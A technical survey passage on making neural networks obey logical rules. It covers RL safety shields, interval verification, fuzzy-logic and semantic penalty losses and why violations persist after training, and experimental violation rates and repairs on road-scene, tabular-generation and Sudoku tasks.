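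A common workaround is to block an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. This doesn't limit the total risk. If a shield permits an extra 2% risk at each step, ten steps can add about 18%.

Heck and colleagues instead start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add choices from a record of the agent's behaviour. After adding each choice, they calculate the highest risk that any agent could reach under the enlarged shield, and keep the choice only if this risk is within the limit. In the corridor example, the shield would permit one of the shortcuts but not both. The order matters because adding a less useful choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a better one.

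The table shows their results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the probability of a failure, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permits.

| Task | Risk limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Limit on each step | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
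| Drone delivery | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |

In these examples, the shield with a limit on each step either blocked as much as the strictest shield or blocked nothing. The shield built from records stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the strictest shield.

Heck and colleagues also built shields while the agent was in use, adding choices after each complete run. These shields permitted nearly as much as those built from existing records. Updating the shield during a run would lose the guarantee, even if every version were safe by itself. In the corridor example, a shield updated according to where the robot goes could permit whichever shortcut the robot reaches, and the robot would always crash.

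### When the model of the environment is wrong

All these proofs assume that the model includes everything that can happen. Suppose a pressure surge adds 3 litres to the tank in one second, which the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so their construction treats any excluded observation as a win for the controller. After that observation, the shield permits every action. A developer who wants protection from surges has to add a separate response, such as an emergency shut-off.

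*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that detects when its assumptions fail and repairs its specification while the system runs. The shield weakens the agent's goals only when necessary. In tests on Seaquest and a mine pump, agents with this shield complied fully with the logical specification and earned close to the best possible reward. However, it can respond only after the environment departs from the model, which may be too late if the first departure is dangerous.

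A shield can also allow for uncertainty in its model of the environment from the start. Existing shields typically need to know the probability of each outcome of an action, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says is "seldom met in practice". The paper estimates a range for each probability from samples and builds the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as more samples narrow the ranges. The guarantee may no longer hold if the environment changes after the samples are taken.

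### Proofs about a trained network

Checkers and shields work while the system is running. Formal verification tries to prove beforehand that the network obeys a rule for every input in a region, such as all the readings a sensor can produce.

The simplest method calculates an interval for each number inside the network. Suppose a small network sets a motor's power y from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, replace negative values with zero, as units in many real networks do.

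| Quantity | Formula | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first unit | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Input to the second unit | x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 1 |
| y | h₁ − h₂ | −1 to 2 |

The last row proves that the power never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many possible readings. It doesn't show whether the power can be negative. A power of −1 would require h₁ to be 0, which happens only when both readings are 0, and h₂ to be 1, which happens only when the first reading is 1. The interval method misses this conflict because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent.

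Dividing the region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. With 100 squares of side 0.1, the lower bound on the power rises from −1 to −0.1. An exact proof has two cases, depending on whether the second unit is active. If x₁ is at least x₂, the power is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂; otherwise, it is x₁ + x₂. Neither can be negative, so the rule holds.

The example also shows why verification becomes difficult for large networks. Calculating intervals takes only about as much work as running the network a few times, but the bounds tend to get looser with each layer. Exact analysis avoids this looseness, but the number of cases can double with every unit that might be active or inactive, so fifty such units can produce more than a quadrillion cases. Verification tools can rule out many cases without examining each one, but the general problem is NP-hard. A verifier may therefore find a proof,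 find an input that breaks the rule, or run out of time.

### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

Most networks don't learn the required property from data alone. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, consider this a bigger obstacle to verification than the difficulty of the computation. To address this problem, the group's earlier paper, *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022), recommends training the network with a logic-based loss, trying to verify it, and repeating both steps if the proof fails.

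The choice of logic affects how much a perfect training score means. Ślusarz and colleagues call a logic sound if every formula it scores as completely true is true. They prove soundness for DL2, Gödel logic and product logic, but not for Łukasiewicz logic, which scores "if A then B" as completely true whenever B is at least as true as A, even if both are only half true.

Training with a sound logic still doesn't replace verification. If a rule covers a whole region of inputs, the loss has to reflect the worst input in that region, and finding that input can be as hard as verifying the network. Ślusarz and colleagues used random samples instead when they tested the logics on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They measured how often the network obeyed the rule but didn't try to prove that it always did, so their results don't show how many more proofs succeed after this training.

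A network can also obey a rule that a particular method can't prove. The motor network never produces a negative power, so a loss that penalises negative power is zero for every input and doesn't change the weights. The interval method still gives a lower bound of −1 for the power. A developer can put that bound in the loss instead. If the output is h₁ − w × h₂, the lower bound is −w, so training raises the bound by reducing w from its original value of 1. At w = 0, the interval method can prove the rule, but the network now adds the two readings and no longer computes the original function. Training a network to make the proof easier can therefore restrict what the network can do.

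Verification doesn't provide a fallback for inputs outside the verified region. For a controller with a few numerical sensors, a program can check whether each reading lies inside the region and switch to a simpler controller if it doesn't. This check is much harder for images, because nobody has a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian". Where a complete proof isn't feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest bounds on the probability of a violation, proofs about individual components, or guarantees limited to stated operating conditions.

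They also call it an open challenge to establish when guarantees about components extend to the whole system. For the water tank, verification could prove that a network never opens the valve above 93 litres. Whether this prevents an overflow still depends on the assumption that no more than 2 litres per second can flow in.

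## Why a low training penalty can leave violations

If a network is trained with a penalty and then run without a checker or constraint layer, whether it follows the rule depends entirely on its learned weights. Even if the average penalty on the training data is close to zero, the network can still produce residual violations, meaning violations that remain after training. These have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, increasing the weight on the penalty doesn't help with inputs that were missing from the training data.

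### The trade-off with accuracy

Training on "risk + ρ × violation" looks for the lowest total, and the lowest total can include some violation. The limit of 1/ρ that Wang and colleagues put on the excess violation has a short proof. Let f be the network that minimises the total, and let g be the network in the same class with the lowest violation, which is at most u. Then

ρ × violation(f) ≤ risk(f) + ρ × violation(f) ≤ risk(g) + ρ × violation(g) ≤ 1 + ρ × u

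The middle step holds because no network has a lower total than f, and the last because risk can't exceed 1. Dividing by ρ gives

violation(f) ≤ 1/ρ + u

This limits the expected probability of forbidden outputs, not the share of predictions that are forbidden. With independent labels, each prediction that breaks the crossing rule puts a probability of more than 0.125 on forbidden outputs, so the share of forbidden predictions is below 8 × (1/ρ + u). If u is 0 and ρ is 10, the bound allows almost 80% of predictions to break the rule. With u still at 0, guaranteeing less than 1% requires a ρ of 800, and less than one in a million requires a ρ of 8 million.

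These figures describe the worst case. The same chain of inequalities also gives

violation(f) − violation(g) ≤ (risk(g) − risk(f)) / ρ

If g's risk is only 0.01 higher than f's, a ρ of 10 limits the excess violation to 0.001. If g is as accurate as any network in the class, the excess is zero for every positive ρ. The trade-off therefore leaves extra violations only when obeying the rule reduces accuracy, either because the data contain exceptions to the rule or because no network in the class can be both accurate and compliant.

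The shape of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number x, the data favour x = 1, and the rule requires x = 0. With a squared penalty, the total is

(x − 1)²/2 + ρx²/2

The slope of the total loss is x − 1 + ρx, which is zero at x = 1/(1 + ρ). A ρ of 9 leaves x at 0.1 and a ρ of 99 leaves it at 0.01, but no finite ρ brings it to 0. As x approaches 0, the slope of the penalty also approaches 0, while the slope of the data term approaches −1.

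The penalty ρ|x| behaves differently because its slope is ρ for every positive x, however small. If ρ is below 1, the minimum is at x = 1 − ρ. If ρ is 1 or more, the total rises on both sides of 0, so the minimum is at exactly x = 0. DL2's loss for the comparison s ≤ t, max(s − t, 0), also has a constant slope wherever the comparison fails, so a finite weight can remove a violation completely.

However, the required weight depends on how steeply the data loss falls as the rule is broken. That slope is 1 in this example, but a developer doesn't know it in advance for a real network. The sharp corner at 0 also makes it harder for training to settle. With ρ at 2 and a fixed step size of 0.1, x keeps jumping around between about −0.1 and 0.3. It settles at 0 only if the steps shrink over time.

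### Scores that don't match the prediction

A low loss is reassuring only if it implies that the final prediction obeys the rule. The object that scored 0.60 for crossing, 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist breaks the crossing rule at a threshold of 0.5, but the four losses below have very different values for it. The last column gives the range in which each loss guarantees that the prediction obeys this rule.

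| Method | Truth or probability of the rule | Loss | Loss that rules out a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel logic | 0.45 | 0.55 | Below 0.5 |
| Product logic | 0.802 | 0.198 | Below 0.125 |
| Semantic loss | 0.802 | 0.221 | Below 0.134 |
| Łukasiewicz logic | 1 | 0 | None |

Gödel logic has the closest match between loss and prediction. Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, prove that applying the threshold before or after evaluating a formula gives the same answer. They work with raw scores and a threshold of 0. Bizzaro and Daniele, in *Logic of Hypotheses*, state the result for scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The proof checks each operation:

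- min(a, b) is above 0.5 exactly when both a and b are.
- max(a, b) is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is.
- 1 − a is above 0.5 exactly when a is below 0.5.

These are the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not", so the match holds for any formula that combines them. A Gödel truth above 0.5 means the prediction obeys the rule, and a truth below 0.5 means the prediction breaks it. The theorem excludes scores of exactly 0.5, where a label and its negation would have the same truth.

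Bizzaro and Daniele point out that product and Łukasiewicz logic lack this property. Suppose another object scores 0.90 for crossing, 0.51 for pedestrian and 0.10 for cyclist. The prediction "crossing, pedestrian" obeys the rule, but product logic gives the rule a truth value of 0.603 for this object, compared with 0.802 for the object that breaks it. So no single cut-off on the product score can separate predictions that obey the rule from those that break it.

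For semantic loss, a sufficiently low value does rule out a violation, but that value can be extremely small. Xu and colleagues define the loss by drawing each label independently. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction gives each label its more probable value, so a random draw matches the prediction on each label with a probability of at least 0.5. The probability of matching all n labels in the rule is at least 2⁻ⁿ. If the prediction is forbidden, the admissible combinations can share at most the remaining 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore

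semantic loss ≥ −ln(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

Any loss below this margin rules out a violation. The margin is 0.134 for the three labels in the crossing rule, about 0.001 for ten labels and about 0.000001 for 20, roughly halving with each extra label. When the number of labels n is 25 or more, the 32-bit numbers that many networks use can round a probability of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ to exactly 1. The program would then compute a loss of zero for a forbidden prediction.

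The margin can't be larger for a rule that forbids a single combination, as the crossing rule does. Scores of 0.501, 0.499 and 0.499 break the crossing rule with a loss of 0.1344. Stricter rules can have a much larger margin. If changing any one label in an admissible output always makes it inadmissible, as with "exactly one of n labels" or a path across a grid, the margin is ln 2, or about 0.69, for any number of labels.

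This is because the probability of obeying the rule changes linearly with each score. Among all scores that lead to a given forbidden prediction, the probability is therefore highest when every score is 0, 1 or 0.5. The label combinations that remain possible are then equally probable. Changing one of the labels with a score of 0.5 makes each allowed combination forbidden, so at most half of the possible combinations can be allowed.

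The smaller the margin, the more violations can occur at a low average loss. For a clause with ten labels, a network could violate the clause on every input and still have an average semantic loss of 0.01.

### Where training gets stuck

The close match in Gödel logic doesn't ensure that training reaches a truth value above 0.5. Daniele and van Krieken prove that gradient steps on a Gödel formula work like a simple logic solver. Each step adjusts the score of one label, chosen from a clause that the current prediction breaks. This kind of solver can get stuck where no single adjustment helps, even when another assignment would satisfy the rule.

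In their earlier comparison of fuzzy operators, van Krieken and colleagues give a formula that shows how this happens. For road objects, it could mean "every object is a vehicle or a pedestrian, and every vehicle has wheels". Suppose a network gives an object 0.4 for vehicle, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for wheels. The first half of the rule has the lower truth value, so training raises the vehicle score. Once that score passes 0.5, the second half has the lower truth value, so training lowers the vehicle score, which then moves back and forth around 0.5 indefinitely. Raising either of the other two scores would solve the problem, but their gradients are always zero. Gradient descent from random starting scores found a solution to this formula in 88.8% of cases.

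Daniele and van Krieken add random noise to the scores during training, which helps the search leave such points. They tested the method on standard logic problems and on Sudoku puzzles given as images. The noise makes finding a solution more likely but does not guarantee it.

Other logics can have no slope over large regions. The Łukasiewicz "and" of n statements stays at zero unless their truth values add up to more than n − 1. For ten statements, the average truth value must exceed 0.9. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that only 1/n! of all possible inputs have a slope, which is half of them for two statements but about one in 3.6 million for ten. A rule that must hold for every object in a batch is a long "and", so training has no slope to follow until nearly every object already obeys the rule. This failure is at least visible, because the loss stays high.

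Product logic has a nonzero slope almost everywhere, but the slope can be smallest where the network most needs correcting. It scores "a and b" as a × b, so the slope with respect to a is b. Each slope is therefore 0.1 when both values are 0.1, and 0.9 when both are 0.9. Taking the logarithm fixes this for a plain "and", because the slope with respect to a becomes 1/a, which grows as a shrinks.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

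A network can satisfy the rule "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" by learning to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, or by predicting "crossing" less often. The second way is often easier. For an object that scores 0.1 on all three labels, lowering the crossing score reduces the product loss nine times as fast as raising the pedestrian or cyclist score (a slope of 0.81 compared with 0.09). Most objects on a road aren't crossing it, so most of the training signal from this rule lowers the crossing score.

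Van Krieken and colleagues use the rule "all ravens are black" to illustrate the general problem. If a network scores an object 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black, following the slope of the rule's product version moves the scores to about 0.3 for raven and 1 for black. The network was fairly confident that it saw a raven, and training on the rule alone removed that confidence. Starting from 0.4 and 0.3, the same procedure would take raven to 0 and leave black at about 0.43.

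They also measured this effect on handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images and rules about whether two images show the same digit. With product logic, only 8% of the total correction went to the conclusions of the rules, and the rest went to the premises. About 99% of the corrections to premises were in the right direction, but random guessing could do nearly as well because most premises are false for any given pair of images. Despite this imbalance, accuracy rose from 95.2% without the rules to 96.5% with them.

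Denying the premise doesn't violate the rule and can be correct, but it lowers the penalty without teaching the network how the labels are connected. When the network later processes an object that is clearly crossing, it may confidently predict "crossing" without predicting either "pedestrian" or "cyclist".

### The cost of treating labels as independent

Most systems that use semantic loss give each label its own probability and treat the labels as independent once the input is known. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, examine what this does to training. One of their examples is the rule that a traffic light does not show red and green at once. If the network gives red a probability r and green a probability g, the rule holds with probability

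1 − r × g

This equals 1 only if r or g is 0. To bring the loss to zero, the network has to be certain that one particular light is off, even if the image gives no reason to choose between them. They prove that for every rule that excludes something, the loss reaches zero only when the network is certain about enough labels to guarantee the rule, whatever values the others take.

A network that is honestly uncertain therefore keeps some forbidden probability. Suppose that exactly one light is on in a set of blurred images, red in half of them and green in the other half, and the network can't tell which. The standard loss for labelled examples is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5, which gives "both lights" a probability of 25%. Adding semantic loss with weight ρ moves the lowest point to a shared probability p that satisfies

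(2 + 2ρ) × p² + p − 1 = 0

With ρ at 1, p is about 0.39 and the forbidden combination has a probability of 15%. With ρ at 10, p is about 0.19 and the forbidden combination has a probability of about 4%. At a threshold of 0.5, both networks predict that neither light is on, which obeys the rule but is wrong for every image in the set.

Independence also makes the loss harder to minimise. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, and the only feedback is that they add up to 3. The digits could be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, and the loss is zero only when the network assigns probability 1 to one of these pairs. If it has learned to predict 1 and 2 with certainty but the image shows 0 and 3, it has to pass through less certain predictions to reach the right answer. Halfway between the two pairs, the probability of a total of 3 is only 0.5, so the loss rises from 0 to 0.69 before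 it falls again. Van Krieken and colleagues show that all the zero-loss solutions in digit addition are isolated in this way. Under the traffic-light rule, the zero-loss solutions are connected, because a network can move from "only red" to "only green" through "neither light" without raising the loss.

The proofs concern the network's output probabilities, and how those depend on the weights adds further complications. A network that can represent any distribution over whole combinations avoids both problems at the level of probabilities.

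### Violations that the training sample misses

The problems described so far can occur on the training data itself. A network that obeys the rule on all its training inputs may still break it on new inputs from the same source, partly because training selects weights that do well on the training inputs.

Suppose a developer chooses among 1,000 networks that each break a rule on 1% of inputs, independently of one another. On 500 training inputs, each network has a 0.66% chance of showing no violations. About seven of the 1,000 will therefore show none, and a procedure that picks the network with the lowest measured violation rate will choose one of them, even though its true rate is still 1%.

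The complexity term in the sampling bound accounts for this selection. Wang and colleagues combine that bound with the 1/ρ limit. If a network minimises the objective on its training data, including m unlabelled inputs for the rule, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

true violation ≤ 1/ρ + u + complexity term + 2 × √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.027. Even if u and the complexity term were both zero, a ρ of 100 would give a bound of 0.037. For the crossing rule, this allows up to 30% of predictions to be forbidden. A particular network may violate the rule far less often than the bound allows, but the theoretical guarantee is weak even at sample sizes that would be large for many projects.

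Testing the finished network on fresh inputs gives much stronger evidence than a low training penalty, because training could not adapt the network to those inputs. But it takes about 3 million fresh inputs with no violations to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one prediction in a million breaks the rule. If the developer retrains the network to remove a violation found in the test, those inputs are no longer fresh.

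### When the inputs change

The sampling bound assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Suppose 99.9% of a driving system's training images show daylight and 0.1% show night. The network assigns forbidden outputs zero probability in daylight and 40% probability at night, so its average violation in training is only 0.0004. If half of the driving then takes place at night, the same network's average violation rises to 0.2.

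The penalty did little to prevent this because it weights inputs by how common they are. With ρ at 10, removing the entire night-time violation would lower the objective by only 0.004. Training would keep the violation if removing it raised the overall risk by more than 0.004.

A developer who knows how much the inputs can change can still bound the average violation. If no kind of input becomes more than w times as common as it was in training, the average violation can grow by at most a factor of w. In the example, night images became 500 times as common, and 500 × 0.0004 is exactly 0.2. But if a kind of input that never appeared in training, such as snow, turns up in use, no finite w exists and the training figures give no bound. A larger sample from the original source wouldn't help.

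### When soft training would leave no violations

Together, these causes imply conditions under which a network trained with a penalty would never break its rule. A developer can check some of these conditions fully and others only in part.

| Condition | How a developer can check it |
|---|---|
| Some network in the class obeys the rule on every input | Often on paper. A network that never predicts "crossing" obeys the crossing rule. |
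| Obeying the rule costs no accuracy, or the penalty outweighs the cost | Partly, by counting labelled examples that break the rule. The exact cost depends on networks that training may never find. |
| A low enough loss rules out a forbidden prediction | On paper, for each rule and each type of loss. |
| Training reaches that loss on every training input | By looking at the highest loss instead of the average, or by testing each prediction against the rule. |
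| The network also obeys the rule on inputs outside the training data | With fresh samples, up to a statistical limit, or with a proof that covers a stated region. |
| The inputs in use come from the same source or region | For simple sensor readings, by checking their range. For images, only roughly. |

If direct testing shows that every training prediction obeys the rule, then for those inputs it doesn't matter whether the penalty was strong enough or which logic it used. The main difficulty is untested inputs, since no value of the training loss can establish whether the network obeys the rule on them.

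Gödel logic can help prove that the rule holds for those inputs. On raw scores with a threshold of 0, "not a" is −a, and "a or b" is max(a, b), which equals b + max(0, a − b). Many networks use max(0, x) in their hidden units, so a developer can attach the rule to the end of the network as a few extra units. A verifier can then try to prove that the output of these units stays above 0 for every input in a region. If the proof succeeds, the network has no violations in that region, whatever its training penalty was.

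## How often trained networks break their rules in experiments

Measured violation rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the rules, the network, the inputs and what the researchers count as a violation.

### Road scenes with 243 rules

The crossing rule and the traffic-light rule both come from ROAD-R, a dataset that Giunchiglia and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Boxes mark the road users and traffic lights, and each box can have any of 41 labels: 10 for the agent ("car"), 19 for its actions ("turn left") and 12 for its location ("junction").

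The researchers wrote 243 rules about these labels. They kept only rules that every labelled box obeys, so the training examples contain no exceptions. For example, they dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some boxes had both labels by mistake. The rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

| Type of rule | Number | Example | What breaks it |
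|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels exclude each other | 214 | A traffic light is not both red and green | Predicting both |
| One label requires another | 27 | Anything crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist | Predicting the first without any of the others |
| Every box needs a label from a list | 2 | Every box has an agent | Predicting nothing from the list |

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video detectors on the labelled boxes without using the rules, then counted violations at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. *Machine Learning with Requirements* gives a slightly lower minimum of 89% for the same results. Most of the predictions broke roughly two rules.

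More accurate detectors didn't break fewer rules. RCGRU, the most accurate of the six on the main measure, had a higher violation rate than C2D, the least accurate.

### Contradictions and missing labels

The detectors' violation rate was above 90%, but many of the violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, because it has no agent and no location. The label "car" alone also breaks two, because a car needs both an action and a location. The detectors also averaged roughly two violations per prediction. This explanation is inferred from the rules and the averages, and Giunchiglia and colleagues did not measure it.

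Raising the threshold can only remove labels, so it can't create a new conflict between two labels. If the boxes stay the same, the increase in inadmissible predictions between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 must come from missing labels. Some of these predictions may be correct, because detectors also propose boxes that contain no road user. The right prediction for such a box is no labels, but the rules count that as a violation.

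A car's planning software can make little use of an object with no location, but it can treat the missing information as unknown, whereas a contradiction gives it two incompatible instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, all six detectors also produced contradictions, labelling at least one traffic light as both red and green and at least one road user as both a pedestrian and a cyclist. One detector correctly labelled a light as red, then labelled it as both red and green one frame later.

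### Other networks trained without rules

The counting method also affects the results for diabetes risk in *Machine Learning with Requirements*. The researchers counted a patient if the predicted risk fell at least once between the one-year and ten-year predictions. Logistic regression and random forests, two fairly simple methods, made this error for about 20% of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, made it for over 99%. These figures don't show how far the predicted risk fell, and the researchers think the direct harm from such errors is probably limited in this example.

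The violation rate of networks that generate artificial data can vary a lot between tasks. Researchers use such data when, for instance, privacy rules prevent them from sharing real medical records. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested five generators on six tables of real data. Each table had between 4 and 31 rules, written as linear inequalities. For example, one rule was that a patient's highest haemoglobin level can't be below their lowest.

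| Data set | Lowest violation rate of the five generators (%) | Highest violation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| URL | 3.0 | 11.1 |
| LCLD | 3.9 | 100.0 |
| Heloc | 41.6 | 57.0 |
| News | 44.8 | 72.6 |
| FSP | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| WiDS | 78.2 | 99.9 |

On LCLD, one generator broke at least one rule in every record, while another did so in fewer than 4% of records. Every generator did badly on WiDS. A single broken rule makes a record inadmissible, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a network breaks each rule often. If a generator broke each of 31 rules in 10% of records, independently of the others, about 96% of its records would break at least one.

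Some networks learn the rules from examples alone. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) measured violations on 11 data sets where each item can have several labels. An ordinary network trained without the rules broke them in at most 0.1% of predictions on seven of the data sets and in between 10% and 20% on the other four.

The same paper tested a network that predicts labels in sequence, so each label can depend on the earlier ones. On those four data sets, its violation rate was zero or close to it, again without enforcement. Predicting each label separately, as most multi-label networks do, therefore seems to be part of the problem. But on Cal500, where the ordinary network had no measured violations, the sequential network broke the rules in 3.6% of predictions.

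### Adding the rules to the loss

Giunchiglia and colleagues next trained the six road-scene detectors with a penalty for breaking the rules. They tried Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz logic, each with penalty weights of 1, 10 and 100. No combination significantly reduced the number of inadmissible predictions.

With the best choice of logic and weight, the penalty did improve every detector's mean average precision, the main measure of accuracy. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector gives correct labels higher scores than wrong ones. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box closely enough. The best weight was never 100.

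The large number of rules may partly explain why compliance didn't improve. A prediction that breaks two of the 243 rules still satisfies more than 99% of them, so a penalty averaged over all the rules is small. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) used such an average with a weight of 10. A detector that gives every label for a box a score of zero breaks two rules, and its penalty for that box is only 10 × 2/243, or about 0.08.

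Even so, the penalty helped the detector when labelled data were scarce. With 20% of the labelled data, Gödel logic raised the detector's score from 26.81 to 30.76. With all of it, Gödel logic lowered the score from 33.39 to 32.16, while Łukasiewicz logic raised it to 34.42. A gain in accuracy from a logical penalty is therefore not evidence that the network obeys the rules.

Semantic loss had a much larger effect on compliance in the 2018 experiments by Xu and colleagues with grid paths and sushi rankings.

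| Task | Training | Obeys the rule (%) | Completely correct (%) | Individual labels correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Ordinary | 6.99 | 5.62 | 85.91 |
| Grid paths | With semantic loss | 69.89 | 28.51 | 83.14 |
| Sushi rankings | Ordinary | 2.72 | 1.01 | 75.78 |
| Sushi rankings | With semantic loss | 55.28 | 13.59 | 72.43 |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, even though the path test had only 320 grids. But with semantic loss, about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. Many of the newly valid outputs were still incorrect. Valid paths became ten times as common and correct paths five times as common, so the share of valid paths that were correct fell from about 80% with ordinary training to 41% with semantic loss.

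Xu and colleagues chose difficult rules and simple networks to show the effect of semantic loss rather than get the best score. Larger networks might have done better, although semantic loss also fell far short of full compliance on the hardest tasks in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026).

Penalties have come closest to removing violations when the rule concerns only a few outputs. For example, DL2's rule about cars, trucks and dogs compared two numbers, and the penalty left violations on only 0.32% of sampled images. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) also reports that training a navigation network with constraints made its predictions obey them drastically more often. The researchers still set out to verify the network afterwards, because such training doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the constraints.

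*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) reports better compliance from a loss designed to stop networks from satisfying rules in unintended ways, such as by predicting that a rule's premise is false. It says the loss largely avoids these shortcuts.

A low violation rate may not be enough in practice. In the 2026 robot simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the network trained with a penalty broke few constraints, but the robot still hit obstacles.

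### Repairing the predictions

Giunchiglia and colleagues also corrected the road-scene predictions at test time with a MaxSAT solver, a program that assigns true and false values so that every compulsory condition holds and the total penalty for breaking optional ones is as low as possible. The 243 rules were compulsory, and keeping each of the network's 41 original decisions was optional. This problem is NP-complete in general, but the solver took at most a few thousandths of a second per prediction.

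They tried several ways of setting the penalty for changing a label. In the simplest, the penalty is the same for every label, so the solver makes as few changes as possible. In the most detailed, the penalty is higher if the network is usually reliable on that label and its score strongly supports the original decision. The table shows the results for RCGRU.

| Version of the detector | Inadmissible predictions | Mean average precision |
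|---|---|---|
| Original | At least 92% | 30.78 |
| Penalty in training (Łukasiewicz) | No significant reduction | 31.78 |
| Repair with the fewest changes | None | 30.56 |
| Repair weighted by reliability | None | 30.78 |
| Penalty and weighted repair | None | 31.81 |

The last version had the highest score of all the detectors in the study. The penalty accounted for almost all of its gain in accuracy, while its compliance came entirely from the repair. The gain is slightly overstated because the researchers report the best result from several penalty weights and thresholds.

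Repairing predictions with the fewest possible changes lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. One possible reason is that when a prediction has no labels, the solver can satisfy the rules with a single change only by adding a traffic light, since every other agent also needs an action and a location. If the network has missed a car, this repair produces an imaginary traffic light. Giunchiglia and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it fits their finding that a repair should take the network's reliability into account. The weighted repair never lowered a detector's accuracy, but the largest gain was only 0.18 points.

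The guarantee applies only at the threshold used for the repair. The solver moves the score of each changed label to 0.001 above or below that threshold, so using a higher threshold afterwards could remove a label that the solver added and make the prediction inadmissible again. Average precision summarises performance across many thresholds, so the two columns of results don't describe exactly the same use of the detector.

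### Generated tables with a constraint layer

Stoian and colleagues used a constraint layer to reduce the violation rate of all five data generators to zero. The layer sets the values in a record one at a time and keeps each within the limits that the rules and the earlier values impose. Like Casper, it combines the rules in advance so that the earlier values always leave at least one allowed value for the next.

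Suppose x₁ must be at least x₂, and x₂ must be above 5. Together these rules imply a third, that x₁ must be above 5. If the generator produces x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 3, the layer raises x₁ to just above 5, then does the same for x₂. Without the third rule, it could leave x₁ at 3, and no value of x₂ would then satisfy the other two.

The absence of rule violations in this experiment confirms that the program works as intended. For records outside the test, the evidence is the proof, which requires only that the rules don't contradict each other. A developer can also add the layer to an existing generator.

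This first version accepts only rules that must all hold together. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives an example that it can't handle: if the sum of two values is above 10, the difference between two others must be below 5. A record can satisfy this rule with either a low sum or a small difference. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, extended the layer to such rules. The extended layer again removed every violation, including from generators that had often broken the rules. Models trained on the resulting data also performed better, with F1 improvements of up to 21.4%.

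### Sudoku with fewer given digits

Sudoku lets researchers make the inputs harder without changing the rules. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), the paper that introduced AKOrN, compared several neural solvers trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits. The researchers first tested the solvers on 1,000 similar puzzles, then on puzzles with only 17 to 34. The table gives the share of grids each solver completed correctly.

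| Solver | 31–42 given digits (%) | 17–34 given digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| RRN | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent Transformer | 100 | 30.3 |
| IRED | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | 100 | 89.5 |

The figures for SATNet and AKOrN match those that Kong and colleagues use to argue for symbolic checking. The Recurrent Transformer's results support that argument at least as well. It solved all 1,000 familiar puzzles, which would normally be evidence for an error rate below about 0.3% on puzzles of that kind, but it failed on almost 70% of the harder set.

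Kong and colleagues count AKOrN's remaining 10.5% as rule violations, although the original paper reports only whether the grid was correct. The two measures are equivalent for a proper Sudoku puzzle because it has exactly one solution, so any other completed grid must repeat a digit in some row, column or box, or change a given digit.

AKOrN's units behave like coupled oscillators, which influence each other until they settle into a stable pattern. During training, the network takes 16 steps to settle. Allowing more steps at test time raised accuracy on the harder puzzles from 17% to 52%. The researchers then ran the network for 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting states per puzzle and kept the answer with the lowest "energy", a number computed from the oscillators' states. This raised accuracy to 89.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across five training runs.

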